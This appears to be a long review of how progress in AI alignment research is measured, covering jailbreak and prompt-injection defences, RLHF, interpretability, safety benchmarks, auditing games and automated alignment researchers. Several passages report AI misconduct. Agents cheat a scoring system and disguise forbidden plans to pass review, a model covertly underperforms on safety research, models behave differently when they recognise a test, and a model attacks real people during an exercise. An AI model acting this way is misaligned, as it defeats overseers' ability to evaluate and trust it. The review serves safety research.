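- stopping jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce content it should refuse
- building models that stay safe even if someone retrains them
- detecting or preventing poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data
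- stopping prompt injection, in which text from an outside source, such as a web page, takes control of an AI assistant
- membership inference, which means working out whether a particular text was in the training data
- unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model after training.

Success is harder to define in these areas. A misclassified image is plainly an error, but "harmful" text has no formal definition. Evaluators often use another language model as the judge, and some of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score, because both miss the same harmful answers. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so two teams that test the same product may be testing different systems.

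Unlearning once meant making a model indistinguishable from one that had never seen a particular item, which was a well-defined problem with exact solutions. Developers now want to remove whole topics, such as knowledge of biological weapons, while keeping the rest of virology, but nobody can list all the items that contributed to such a topic. Membership inference, which tests whether a model was trained on a particular item, has a related problem. Researchers can retrain a small model without the item and compare the two versions, but this is impractical for a large language model because a single training run can cost millions of dollars.

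Attacks on language models are also harder to search for. With images, a computer could find strong attacks automatically, which gave evaluators a reasonable estimate of the worst case. Rando and colleagues report that people still find better attacks on language models than automated methods do. That may be changing, as Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met its goal of building an automated system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the combined participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. The comparison covered only Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons. If the result holds more widely, evaluators will be able to measure the worst case better, though that alone would not make any model safer.

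Eykholt and colleagues agree that defences have stalled, but they blame the standards that researchers apply. After so many defences had failed, reviewers became suspicious of all new ones and often rejected papers for flaws they suspected but could not identify. They expected a defence to be almost perfect, withstand future attacks and work without help from the rest of the system. They judged attacks much more leniently. One published attack on software that detects improper access to hospital records assumed that a member of staff would know about 30 per cent of a week's access requests, or roughly 24,700. Eykholt and colleagues calculate that a doctor who saw 20 patients every day would observe 140 requests in a week.

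They look instead at whether an attacker can damage a real system protected by passwords, monitoring and staff who respond to alarms. For example, suppose a company improves a model so that one attempt in 1,000 gets past its safeguards, down from one in ten. Each attempt is now 100 times less likely to succeed, but someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts still has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63). If the company notices and blocks the attacker after 20 attempts, the chance is only 2 per cent, compared with 88 per cent before the improvement.

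Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are probably harder to attack on average, but say that the worst case has barely improved. Both claims fit the example. Whether the average or the worst case matters more depends on the threat. Monitoring works against an attacker who has to use a company's service and can't easily open another account, but it is useless against one who has a copy of the model. For an attacker with a copy, the worst case is almost all that matters.

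Rando and colleagues want researchers who aim at scientific understanding to return to narrow, well-defined problems. They argue that a field that can't solve those has little hope of solving broader ones. This doesn't quite follow, because a broader problem could be easier. They acknowledge that some researchers think jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than image attacks, since a model only has to avoid giving certain answers, whereas an image classifier has to stay accurate on every image. They reply that the same dangerous knowledge can be expressed in many ways, or requested in harmless-looking pieces.

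### Whether human-feedback research helped

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices, usually with the formula

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

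An answer that scores one point higher than another should therefore win about 73 per cent of the time. Developers then adjust the original system so that its answers score higher.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. The company later used the technique in ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release. Judged by adoption, RLHF would be one of the clearest successes in AI safety. But critics in the field thought its adoption was harmful because it made AI more profitable and so hastened the arrival of dangerous systems. Christiano published a defence of his work in 2023.

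He had never regarded RLHF as a complete solution, because people cannot always tell whether an action is good, and a capable system might behave well only until it could overpower its overseers. He wanted to study ways of fixing these problems, and thought this would be very hard until somebody had built the basic version. So he judges the work by the progress made on the harder problems, minus whatever time was lost because it sped up AI. He warned against treating progress on RLHF as progress on alignment.

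He answers the charge of speeding up AI by arguing that, without his team, others would soon have developed RLHF or used simpler methods that worked nearly as well, such as training a model to imitate good conversations. He attributes most of ChatGPT's success to its being easy to use at a time when the public had not noticed how good language models already were. A later release would soon have made them notice. He also thinks that holding back such improvements would delay AI by less than it seems, because progress would be faster afterwards. His "wild guess" was that his work in those years had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

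The critics have a different view of what would have happened without RLHF. They argue that it was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and earlier models, and that the only other company to have built its own version was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. In their view ChatGPT set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and one critic estimated the extra investment in AI at about $10 billion. Christiano objected that if every important event were credited with that much investment, the total would far exceed the amount actually invested. Project Hindsight's economists had met a similar problem when they tried to divide the value of a missile among the discoveries behind it.

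The two sides were closer than they had seemed once they compared definitions. The critic was counting total AI investment, which was $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano was willing to accept that figure for ChatGPT as a whole. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated eight to 16 weeks.

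Another objection is that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did little good as well as little harm. He replied that most research matters by making things happen sooner, and that an earlier start can be valuable. This is right, but the benefit and the harm then both have to be measured in time. Suppose that RLHF arrived a year early and 50 researchers spent that year studying its flaws, a gain of 50 person-years. Suppose also that 2,000 people will be working on alignment when powerful AI arrives. If RLHF brought that date forward by four days, the field would lose about 22 person-years of research, and if it did so by 12 weeks, about 460. On these invented numbers, the work was worthwhile if Christiano's guess of four days is right and harmful if the critic's guess of 12 weeks is.

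The example also treats early and late research as equally valuable. Christiano expects most of the useful safety work to come when researchers can study systems close to being dangerous, which would make the lost weeks matter more. He also concedes that many of the follow-up ideas started to work only with much larger models than he had expected, so researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. This is the strongest objection to his defence, because it reduces the benefit without depending on any estimate of how much AI sped up.

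Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two counterfactuals:

| Question | Evidence that would favour Christiano | Evidence that would favour the critics |
|---|---|---|
| Did RLHF make the product viable? | Users like a version trained on good conversations almost as much, and it fails no more badly | That version is much worse, or too unreliable to sell |
| Would others have built it soon? | Dated records show unconnected teams already working on it | Other companies began only after seeing OpenAI's results |
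| Did ChatGPT cause the investment? | Google and Microsoft had already planned most of it | Internal documents give ChatGPT as the reason |
| Did alignment research gain from the early start? | Later safety methods depended on findings from 2017 to 2020 | Those methods came from work on later, larger models |

People in the dispute had some evidence on the first question. OpenAI had released one model trained on highly rated answers and a successor trained with RLHF, and Christiano considered the difference modest. But the two models may also have had different training data. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in early 2023. Some observers believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but others replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. A controlled comparison would train the same starting model with each method, and would have to measure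 the worst failures as well as average quality, since embarrassing failures can stop a company from releasing a product.

### Interpretability researchers change their aim

Interpretability researchers try to explain what an AI system does from the activity inside it. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had hoped they would understand the inner workings of AI systems before the systems became overwhelmingly powerful. In December 2026 his company's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-term plan to explain models completely.

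Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how the hopes behind that plan rose and fell. Researchers first looked for single neurons, the simple units of a network, that each stood for one concept, and concluded that there were none. In 2023 they had more success with combinations of neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", and neurons 1 and 3 might mean "chair". A network can represent many more concepts this way than it has neurons. For example, 10,000 neurons form about 50 million pairs.

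By 2024 and 2025, researchers had found serious problems with this approach. Teams that mapped the same model got different maps, and a combination that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to unrelated text. The maps were generally no better than simpler methods for useful tasks such as detecting lies. One simpler method averages a model's internal activity over many texts about a concept and uses the result as a marker for that concept.

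*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved hard to reach, while translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text was going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translation tools, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The team now favours work that should help AI safety immediately or within six to 18 months.

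Besides difficulty, Lindsey cites a growing need for the team's help as a reason. Developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning the models write before answering, and this works less well when a model can solve problems without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems without written reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor. Anthropic's models have also tried to exploit real computer systems and to cover up forbidden actions, and the team has been investigating why.

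Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier and described it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team's leader, Neel Nanda, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he had been influenced by Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model could tell it was being tested. A simple method had worked there, and ambitious reverse-engineering had not helped.

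Both teams used to define success as a full explanation of a model, and now define it as usefulness in current safety work. The new aim lets them find out within months whether a method works, but it is likely to make them undervalue research that takes longer to become useful. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that it is almost impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be used, citing Newton and Darwin. The TRACES study of inventions offers some support, since it found that undirected research was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation. But Newton and Darwin are famous successes, and a company that expects very powerful AI soon may not have 20 years to wait.

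The earlier aim may also be more achievable than it looked. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the start-up Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, gives his example of a neuron that responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects pointed objects, since it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a snail's shell. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

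A sample of 500 neurons is large enough, because the margin of error is only about four percentage points. Cammarata also gives a figure of about 90 per cent for a newer model, but it is less clear whether this measures the same thing as the earlier 1.7 per cent. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that the two figures are not directly comparable. Nanda doubts that knowing a neuron's main meaning is enough, because the neuron could play a different and dangerous part when it fires together with others. By the old standard of a complete explanation, even 90 per cent may therefore leave out the part that safety depends on.

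Anthropic's decision is best read as a judgement about what to pursue, in Laudan's sense, rather than a finding that complete explanation is impossible. Lakatos's chemists gave up on whole-number atomic weights 50 years before physicists explained the exceptions. If Cammarata is right, an evaluator who dismissed the original plan in 2025 would have made a similar mistake, and much sooner.

### How much of the work is done

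According to an estimate published online in 2026, alignment is 10 to 20 per cent done. Its author used a scale of difficulty from Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, that runs from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP problem to "impossible". P versus NP is a question in mathematics about whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. The author asked AI chatbots for rough estimates of the effort put into each of these examples, and compared them with about 10,000 person-years of work on AI safety since 2001. The figures in the third column of the table come from simple division.

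| Project | Estimated person-years | 10,000 person-years as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000 to 30,000 | 33 to 67% |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3 to 3.7 million | About 0.3% |
| P versus NP | 3,000 to 6,000, without a solution | Unknown |

On the comparison alone, alignment could therefore be two-thirds finished or barely begun. The author narrowed this to 10 to 20 per cent by judging that alignment was harder than steam engine safety and probably easier than Apollo, based partly on a review of recent progress. If 10,000 person-years of work have been done so far, the estimate implies a total of 50,000 to 100,000. But 10,000 is the middle of a range from 3,600 to 27,000, and using the whole range gives a total of 18,000 to 270,000.

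Person-years are also an input, the earliest step in the chain from research to results. They are a reasonable guide when a problem can be solved by steady engineering, as steam engine safety mostly was, through better valves, tested materials and decades of boiler inspections. They are a poor guide when a problem needs a new idea. The author accepts this, and says that people who think alignment resembles P versus NP tend to believe that much of the effort so far will not help with superhuman systems. The outcome in this estimate is the safe control of such systems, and even on the author's relatively hopeful view, the field is not on course to achieve it in time unless it grows much faster or gains more time.

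Other researchers have become more optimistic. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He thinks current methods will keep AI under human control. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment research made no further progress.

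They give two main reasons. First, language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and seem to pick up an understanding of human values from it. In 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether AI could ever learn those values, because the most impressive systems at the time learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. Second, progress has been gradual, so researchers can make mistakes on one model and correct them on the next. Many had feared they would have to succeed at the first attempt.

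Little of this good news is a result of alignment research. Companies trained models on human text to make them capable. The optimists are mainly judging how hard the problem turned out to be, and someone could agree with them and still think the research achieved little, just as deaths from stomach cancer fell for reasons that had little to do with treatment. Some of the credit does belong to the field. Researchers now deliberately create small examples of misbehaving models to test remedies on. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, says that basic methods of using AI to help supervise AI have worked better than he expected.

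Dalrymple's odds that AI will cause extinction fell about twelvefold, from roughly 0.82 to 0.07, taking the middle of each range he gave. By Bayes' rule, this is reasonable if the evidence was about 12 times as likely in a world where things go well as in one where AI causes extinction. The replies that Transformer collected give reasons to doubt that it was. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't yet really superhuman. Greenblatt and Leike's colleague Evan Hubinger also expect the crucial difficulties to come with systems that are smarter than people. If today's models would behave fairly well in either world, their good behaviour should not change the odds much.

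Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares AI with nuclear reactors and says that companies would need to make their systems millions of times safer to reduce the risk to levels that society accepts elsewhere. He thinks this is possible but will not happen without regulation. Greenblatt similarly believes that the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, and that international coordination and much more spending on safety could reduce the risk from misaligned AI to about 7 per cent. On this view, the forecast risk of catastrophe is a poor measure of alignment research, because the risk also depends on whether governments and companies use the research.

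## Benchmarks and other intermediate measures of alignment progress

Some intermediate measures of alignment progress count the field's inputs or publications. Others test how current models behave, either on fixed benchmarks or in audits, where investigators look for a flaw that someone has planted in a model.

### Counting papers and money

In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) counted papers in 11 areas, from privacy to value alignment, and found that output had grown strongly since 2015. Their count is a poor measure of progress on alignment because it included many papers on older techniques, such as decision trees and fuzzy systems, and missed some work on alignment itself. As they pointed out, researchers often publish only on blogs or preprint sites, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had decided to keep most of its work private.

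Funding is easier to count than alignment progress. In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced that its Alignment Project was supporting 60 projects and that total funding had reached £27 million. Like the estimate of 10,000 person-years of safety work, the £27 million measures effort and does not depend on whether the projects succeed.

### Safety benchmarks

Benchmarks come closer to the outcome because they test what models do. The security company Gray Swan compares leading models on 17 criteria, including reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. According to Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати*, the reward hacking rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan also measures how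 often attackers can change a model's behaviour by planting instructions in its input. They succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Gaps this large matter to someone choosing a model. But to judge alignment research, we also need to know why one model scores higher than another. It may have had better safety training, or it may just be more capable, in which case commercial development would have raised its score without any alignment research.

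### The "Safetywashing" study

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) measured how strongly scores on safety benchmarks correlate with general capability. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as progress on safety.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have an average of zero and a variance of one, so that benchmarks with more widely spread scores would not count for more.

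They then extracted one common factor, using a method called principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. If z₁ to z₁₂ are a model's rescaled scores and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights, then

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂.

This one number accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation in the chat models' results. A very small Qwen model scored −7.56, and a much larger Mixtral model scored 4.85.

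Finally, they ranked the models by capability and again by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. With n models and no ties, the formula is

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n³ − n).

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four models' ranks differ by one place, so the Spearman rank correlation is 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8.

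The table gives the main results for chat models. A higher safety score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to get lower safety scores.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | 0.62 and 0.79 |
| Knowing everyday ethical norms | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
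| Answering hard questions used in research on supervising AI | 0.78 and 0.89 |
| Coping with altered or deliberately tricky text | 0.46 to 0.82 |
| Avoiding social bias (three main benchmarks) | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Behaving ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's opinions back (sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge that is useful for weapons | −0.88 to −0.81 |

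For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Ren, Basart and colleagues concluded that about half the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability and the computing power used in training. Jailbreak resistance did not improve with capability, which is consistent with the poor record of defences against hostile inputs.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the subject. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent sure. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened. For a model that states the same confidence c in every answer and gets a share p of them right,

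Brier score = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A model that is 95 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time is overconfident, but it gets a better (lower) score of about 0.09. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure based only on the first term had a correlation of 0.20.

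### Why a high correlation does not make a benchmark useless

Researchers can use a safety benchmark to compare training methods on the same model even if its scores correlate with capability. For example, four models of increasing capability might score 40, 50, 60 and 70, and a new training method might add eight points to each score without changing the models' capability. The scores correlate perfectly with capability both before and after, but the benchmark has correctly measured the method's effect.

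Ren, Basart and colleagues knew this, but thought people would stop making such comparisons once a benchmark became popular. Their example was research on corrupted images, where early measures controlled for capability and later work moved away from those measures. This risk is a good reason to publish the correlation beside the score, as they recommended, but a weaker reason to abandon the benchmark.

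Some of the correlations are also of little relevance to how researchers use the questions. In research on supervising AI, an experimenter might test whether a person who cannot answer a hard question reaches the right answer with an AI system's help. The study correlated capability with the system's own accuracy, not with the accuracy of the person it helps.

Companies that train the most capable models may also do the most safety training, which would produce a correlation between capability and safety scores even if capability did nothing for safety. If greater capability does make models repeat fewer falsehoods, the public benefits, although safety researchers can't take credit for the improvement. Ren, Basart and colleagues advised researchers to leave problems like this to ordinary development and work on those that will persist in larger models. That advice makes sense as long as these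 problems keep shrinking as models become more capable.

A low correlation is not evidence of quality either, as they acknowledged. A benchmark that produced random scores would have a correlation near zero. As with a surrogate endpoint, researchers would have to check the benchmark against behaviour in real use.

### Auditing as a field with a number to improve

Researchers can test an alignment audit by having one team train a model to have a hidden flaw, such as a secret goal, and another team try to find it. Because the first team knows what the flaw is, the researchers can check whether the audit found it. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) proposes making this the standard measure of progress in auditing.

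Marks's colleagues at Anthropic had built AI agents that audit models automatically. A person who has found a model's flaw cannot audit that model again without knowing what to look for, but researchers can run an agent many times. They can also compare how often the agent succeeds with and without a new tool. If it finds the flaw in 12 of 40 audits without the tool and in 24 of 40 with it, the tool has doubled the agent's success rate. Marks suggested that an auditing researcher's job is to build tools that raise this rate across a standard set of test models.

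Marks argued that alignment researchers often can't say what would count as progress. Newcomers don't know what to work on, a few senior people's opinions guide the field, and nobody can tell which approaches deserve more money. People who design AI architectures don't have this problem because they agree on which numbers to improve. Auditing had already produced one useful comparison, in which interpretability tools were among those that helped agents most. Marks thought this might be the strongest evidence yet that interpretability was becoming useful for alignment.

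In the comments on the post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that bad metrics are worse than no metrics, because they mislead people. He argued that great scientific advances introduce new concepts, so nobody can specify beforehand which problems they will solve. If physicists after Galileo had picked a number and concentrated on improving it, they would have missed most of the progress that followed. Ngo wanted junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else, instead of improving someone else's proxy.

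Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but replied that Ngo had not shown this metric to be bad. He also argued that people with a real insight should be able to solve a problem that others can't, as atomic physicists did in 1945.

Ngo's objection is a strong argument against making one success rate the aim of all alignment research, but a much weaker one against using that rate to compare auditing tools. A company that has to decide next month whether to release a model needs to know which tools find flaws, even if none of them leads to a new theory.

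Two other commenters raised the more practical question of whether the test models resemble the systems people worry about. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research noted that current models are bad at concealing secret aims, so auditors can often expose those aims just by testing how the models behave. He did not expect this to work on the most dangerous systems. Fabien Roger thought most of the value lay in building good test models. He expected a given method to succeed almost always or almost never against a particular flaw. If so, its average success rate mainly reflects which flaws the designers chose to plant.

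Good test models take a lot of work to build. When Marks wrote, there was only one high-quality model for open-ended audits. He estimated that it had taken eight to twelve months of full-time work, although he thought he could make another in one and a half to three months. He also worried that researchers would develop techniques that worked only on artificial flaws. As one remedy, he suggested auditing models whose faults were discovered after release, such as a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users. This would be closer to real validation, but it could not show how many faults both the public and the auditors had missed.

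Researchers have continued to run auditing games. In December 2025 UK AISI published the results of one that tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Jordan Taylor of the institute wrote in 2026 that investigators can usually find a planted goal if the model is aware of having it, but that this may become much harder as models improve. A high success rate today could therefore be due to good auditing tools or to easy test cases.

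### AI systems that improve the measures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could do this kind of measurable research themselves. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small AI models, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a model with it for about 30 minutes and received a score, then repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

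The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score).

Raising a benchmark score from 0.6 to 0.8 achieves half of the possible improvement, a share of 0.5. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each kind of misbehaviour and took the geometric mean of the shares, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. If a method's shares are 0.8 on two benchmarks and zero on a third, the ordinary average is 0.53 but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by improving only the easy benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly reduced a model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

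For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and reduced misbehaviour in almost all of the automated conversations designed to provoke it. When agents worked on a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. Half an hour of training without help from a stronger model is unlikely to have made the small models much more capable generally, so the gains are some evidence that scores on safety benchmarks can improve through safety training as well as through greater capability.

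As a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours for each method. The agents' best method beat the best human method on each of the seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150. Starting the agents from a human method did not improve their results.

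Chen and colleagues did not consider this a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it probably included some luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the top score would be about five points too high on average, compared with about two points for the top score among four human ideas.

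A monitor and a second review identified cheating by the agents in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4 per cent). In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents built training data that imitated the benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan to pass review. None of these methods was among the reported results, but Chen and colleagues warned that a system more intent on high scores might be harder to catch.

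They also tried the approach on a much stronger model. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Claude Sonnet 5 raised the score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on an automated audit to 65 per cent. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72 per cent. The audit covered the same ten problems, so the scores do not measure overall alignment.

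The study's main limitation is that agents can improve only what people have already learned to measure. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains would persist after extensive further training on other tasks. They note that failures that appear only after days of work would give agents much slower feedback, so progress on alignment might lag behind progress on capability.

thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, cites an OpenAI experiment that presented closely matched coding tasks as either safety research or capability research. GPT-6 Astra met about 10 per cent of the hidden criteria on the tasks presented as safety research and 16 per cent on those presented as capability research. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that this was strategic, and suggested that the model found the safety tasks suspicious but did not openly refuse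 them. Whatever the cause, people who use such a model to test a safety idea could underestimate how well the idea works.

### When models recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score may not predict its behaviour in use. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

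A model can recognise a test without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to measure both recognition and its effect on behaviour. Investigators used interpretability tools to look for signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. They found such signs in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic published little about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

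Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe when dangerous models are more likely to recognise the test. Suppose that before a test we think a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A safe model always passes. A dangerous one always passes if it recognises the test, and otherwise passes 10 per cent of the time. If dangerous models recognise the test 10 per cent of the time, they pass 19 per cent of the time overall, and a pass raises the chance that the model is safe from 50 to 84 per cent. If they recognise it 95 per cent of the time, a pass raises that chance only to 51 per cent.

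This example assumes the worst about how dangerous models respond, but the best direct evidence on current models suggests the opposite. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how well six models, working as AI agents, respected warnings they came across in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

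The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of the gap in behaviour. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time, presumably because it took the warning for a trick. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that they were being evaluated, the success rate did not change significantly. Telling them the right purpose raised it substantially, and telling them the wrong one lowered it substantially.

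OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. The scores were therefore useful for comparing models, even though they did not accurately predict how often each one would misbehave. The study covered only six models and matched tests to real cases only approximately, but it is one of the few attempts to check an alignment benchmark against behaviour outside it.

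A bad result in a test is usually more informative than a good one. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found in simulated repeats that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think that nothing is real. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four leading models, but how reassuring that is depends on whether the models recognised the test.

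Evaluators have responded by making tests more realistic and by looking inside the models. UK AISI built a tool that imitates the conditions in which people use models. Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies, wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internal workings, because a model may recognise a test without saying so (Apollo Research, 2026). OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring of real work and with AI auditors that search for misbehaviour. Monitoring cannot reveal failures that have yet to occur, and auditors create artificial situations that a model may recognise. Realistic tests also go out of date, because an environment that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

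### Holding some measures back

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, October 2026) proposes that researchers test AI systems on requirements held back from training. It starts from the problem that no single measure captures what people want. For example, a self-driving car scored on how closely it imitates human drivers could improve its average score by copying routine driving more exactly while getting worse at avoiding rare hazards.

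They would replace the single measure with a large collection of requirements, each with its own way of scoring errors, its own set of situations and a limit on acceptable error. One requirement might cover stop signs and another sudden obstacles. Once a system meets a requirement, doing better on it earns no extra credit, so excellent routine driving can't make up for collisions. Developers train the system on some requirements and test it on others drawn independently from the same collection. If it meets the first group but fails the second, it has learned to satisfy particular measures without learning what people wanted.

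Passing held-back requirements is much stronger evidence when there are many of them. Suppose researchers draw the requirements at random and can tell exactly whether a system passes each one. If they test only one and the system passes, they can be 95 per cent confident only that it would fail at most 95 per cent of the rest. If it passes all of ten, that limit falls to 26 per cent, and if it passes all of 300, to 1 per cent. Chen and colleagues held back one benchmark for each kind of misbehaviour, so their positive results are encouraging but cover few requirements.

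Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove a more general result, which allows for uncertainty about each requirement. They measure a failure by the square of the amount by which the error exceeds its limit, on a scale from 0 to 1. The quantity of interest is the difference between the average failure over the whole collection and over the training requirements. To estimate it to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, a simple method needs

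N = 8 × ln(4 ÷ δ) ÷ ε² new requirements, with 1 ÷ ε examples of each.

An accuracy of 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence can be reached with 3,506 new requirements with ten examples each, plus the same number of examples for the training requirements, or about 70,000 examples in total. Fewer may sometimes be enough, and a more efficient method needs fewer examples when high accuracy is required. A company could probably generate many of the requirements automatically.

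The proof also depends on finishing the system before testing it. If developers change the system after seeing the results and test it again on the same requirements, those requirements in effect become part of its training.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that their framework does not solve alignment, because someone still has to choose requirements that faithfully represent what people want. The guarantee covers only the collection that the researchers sample from, which will not include dangers that nobody has thought of. People may also disagree about what belongs in the collection. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what drawbacks, rather than treat alignment as a single technical property. A collection that a company writes for its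 customers could leave out harms to everyone else.

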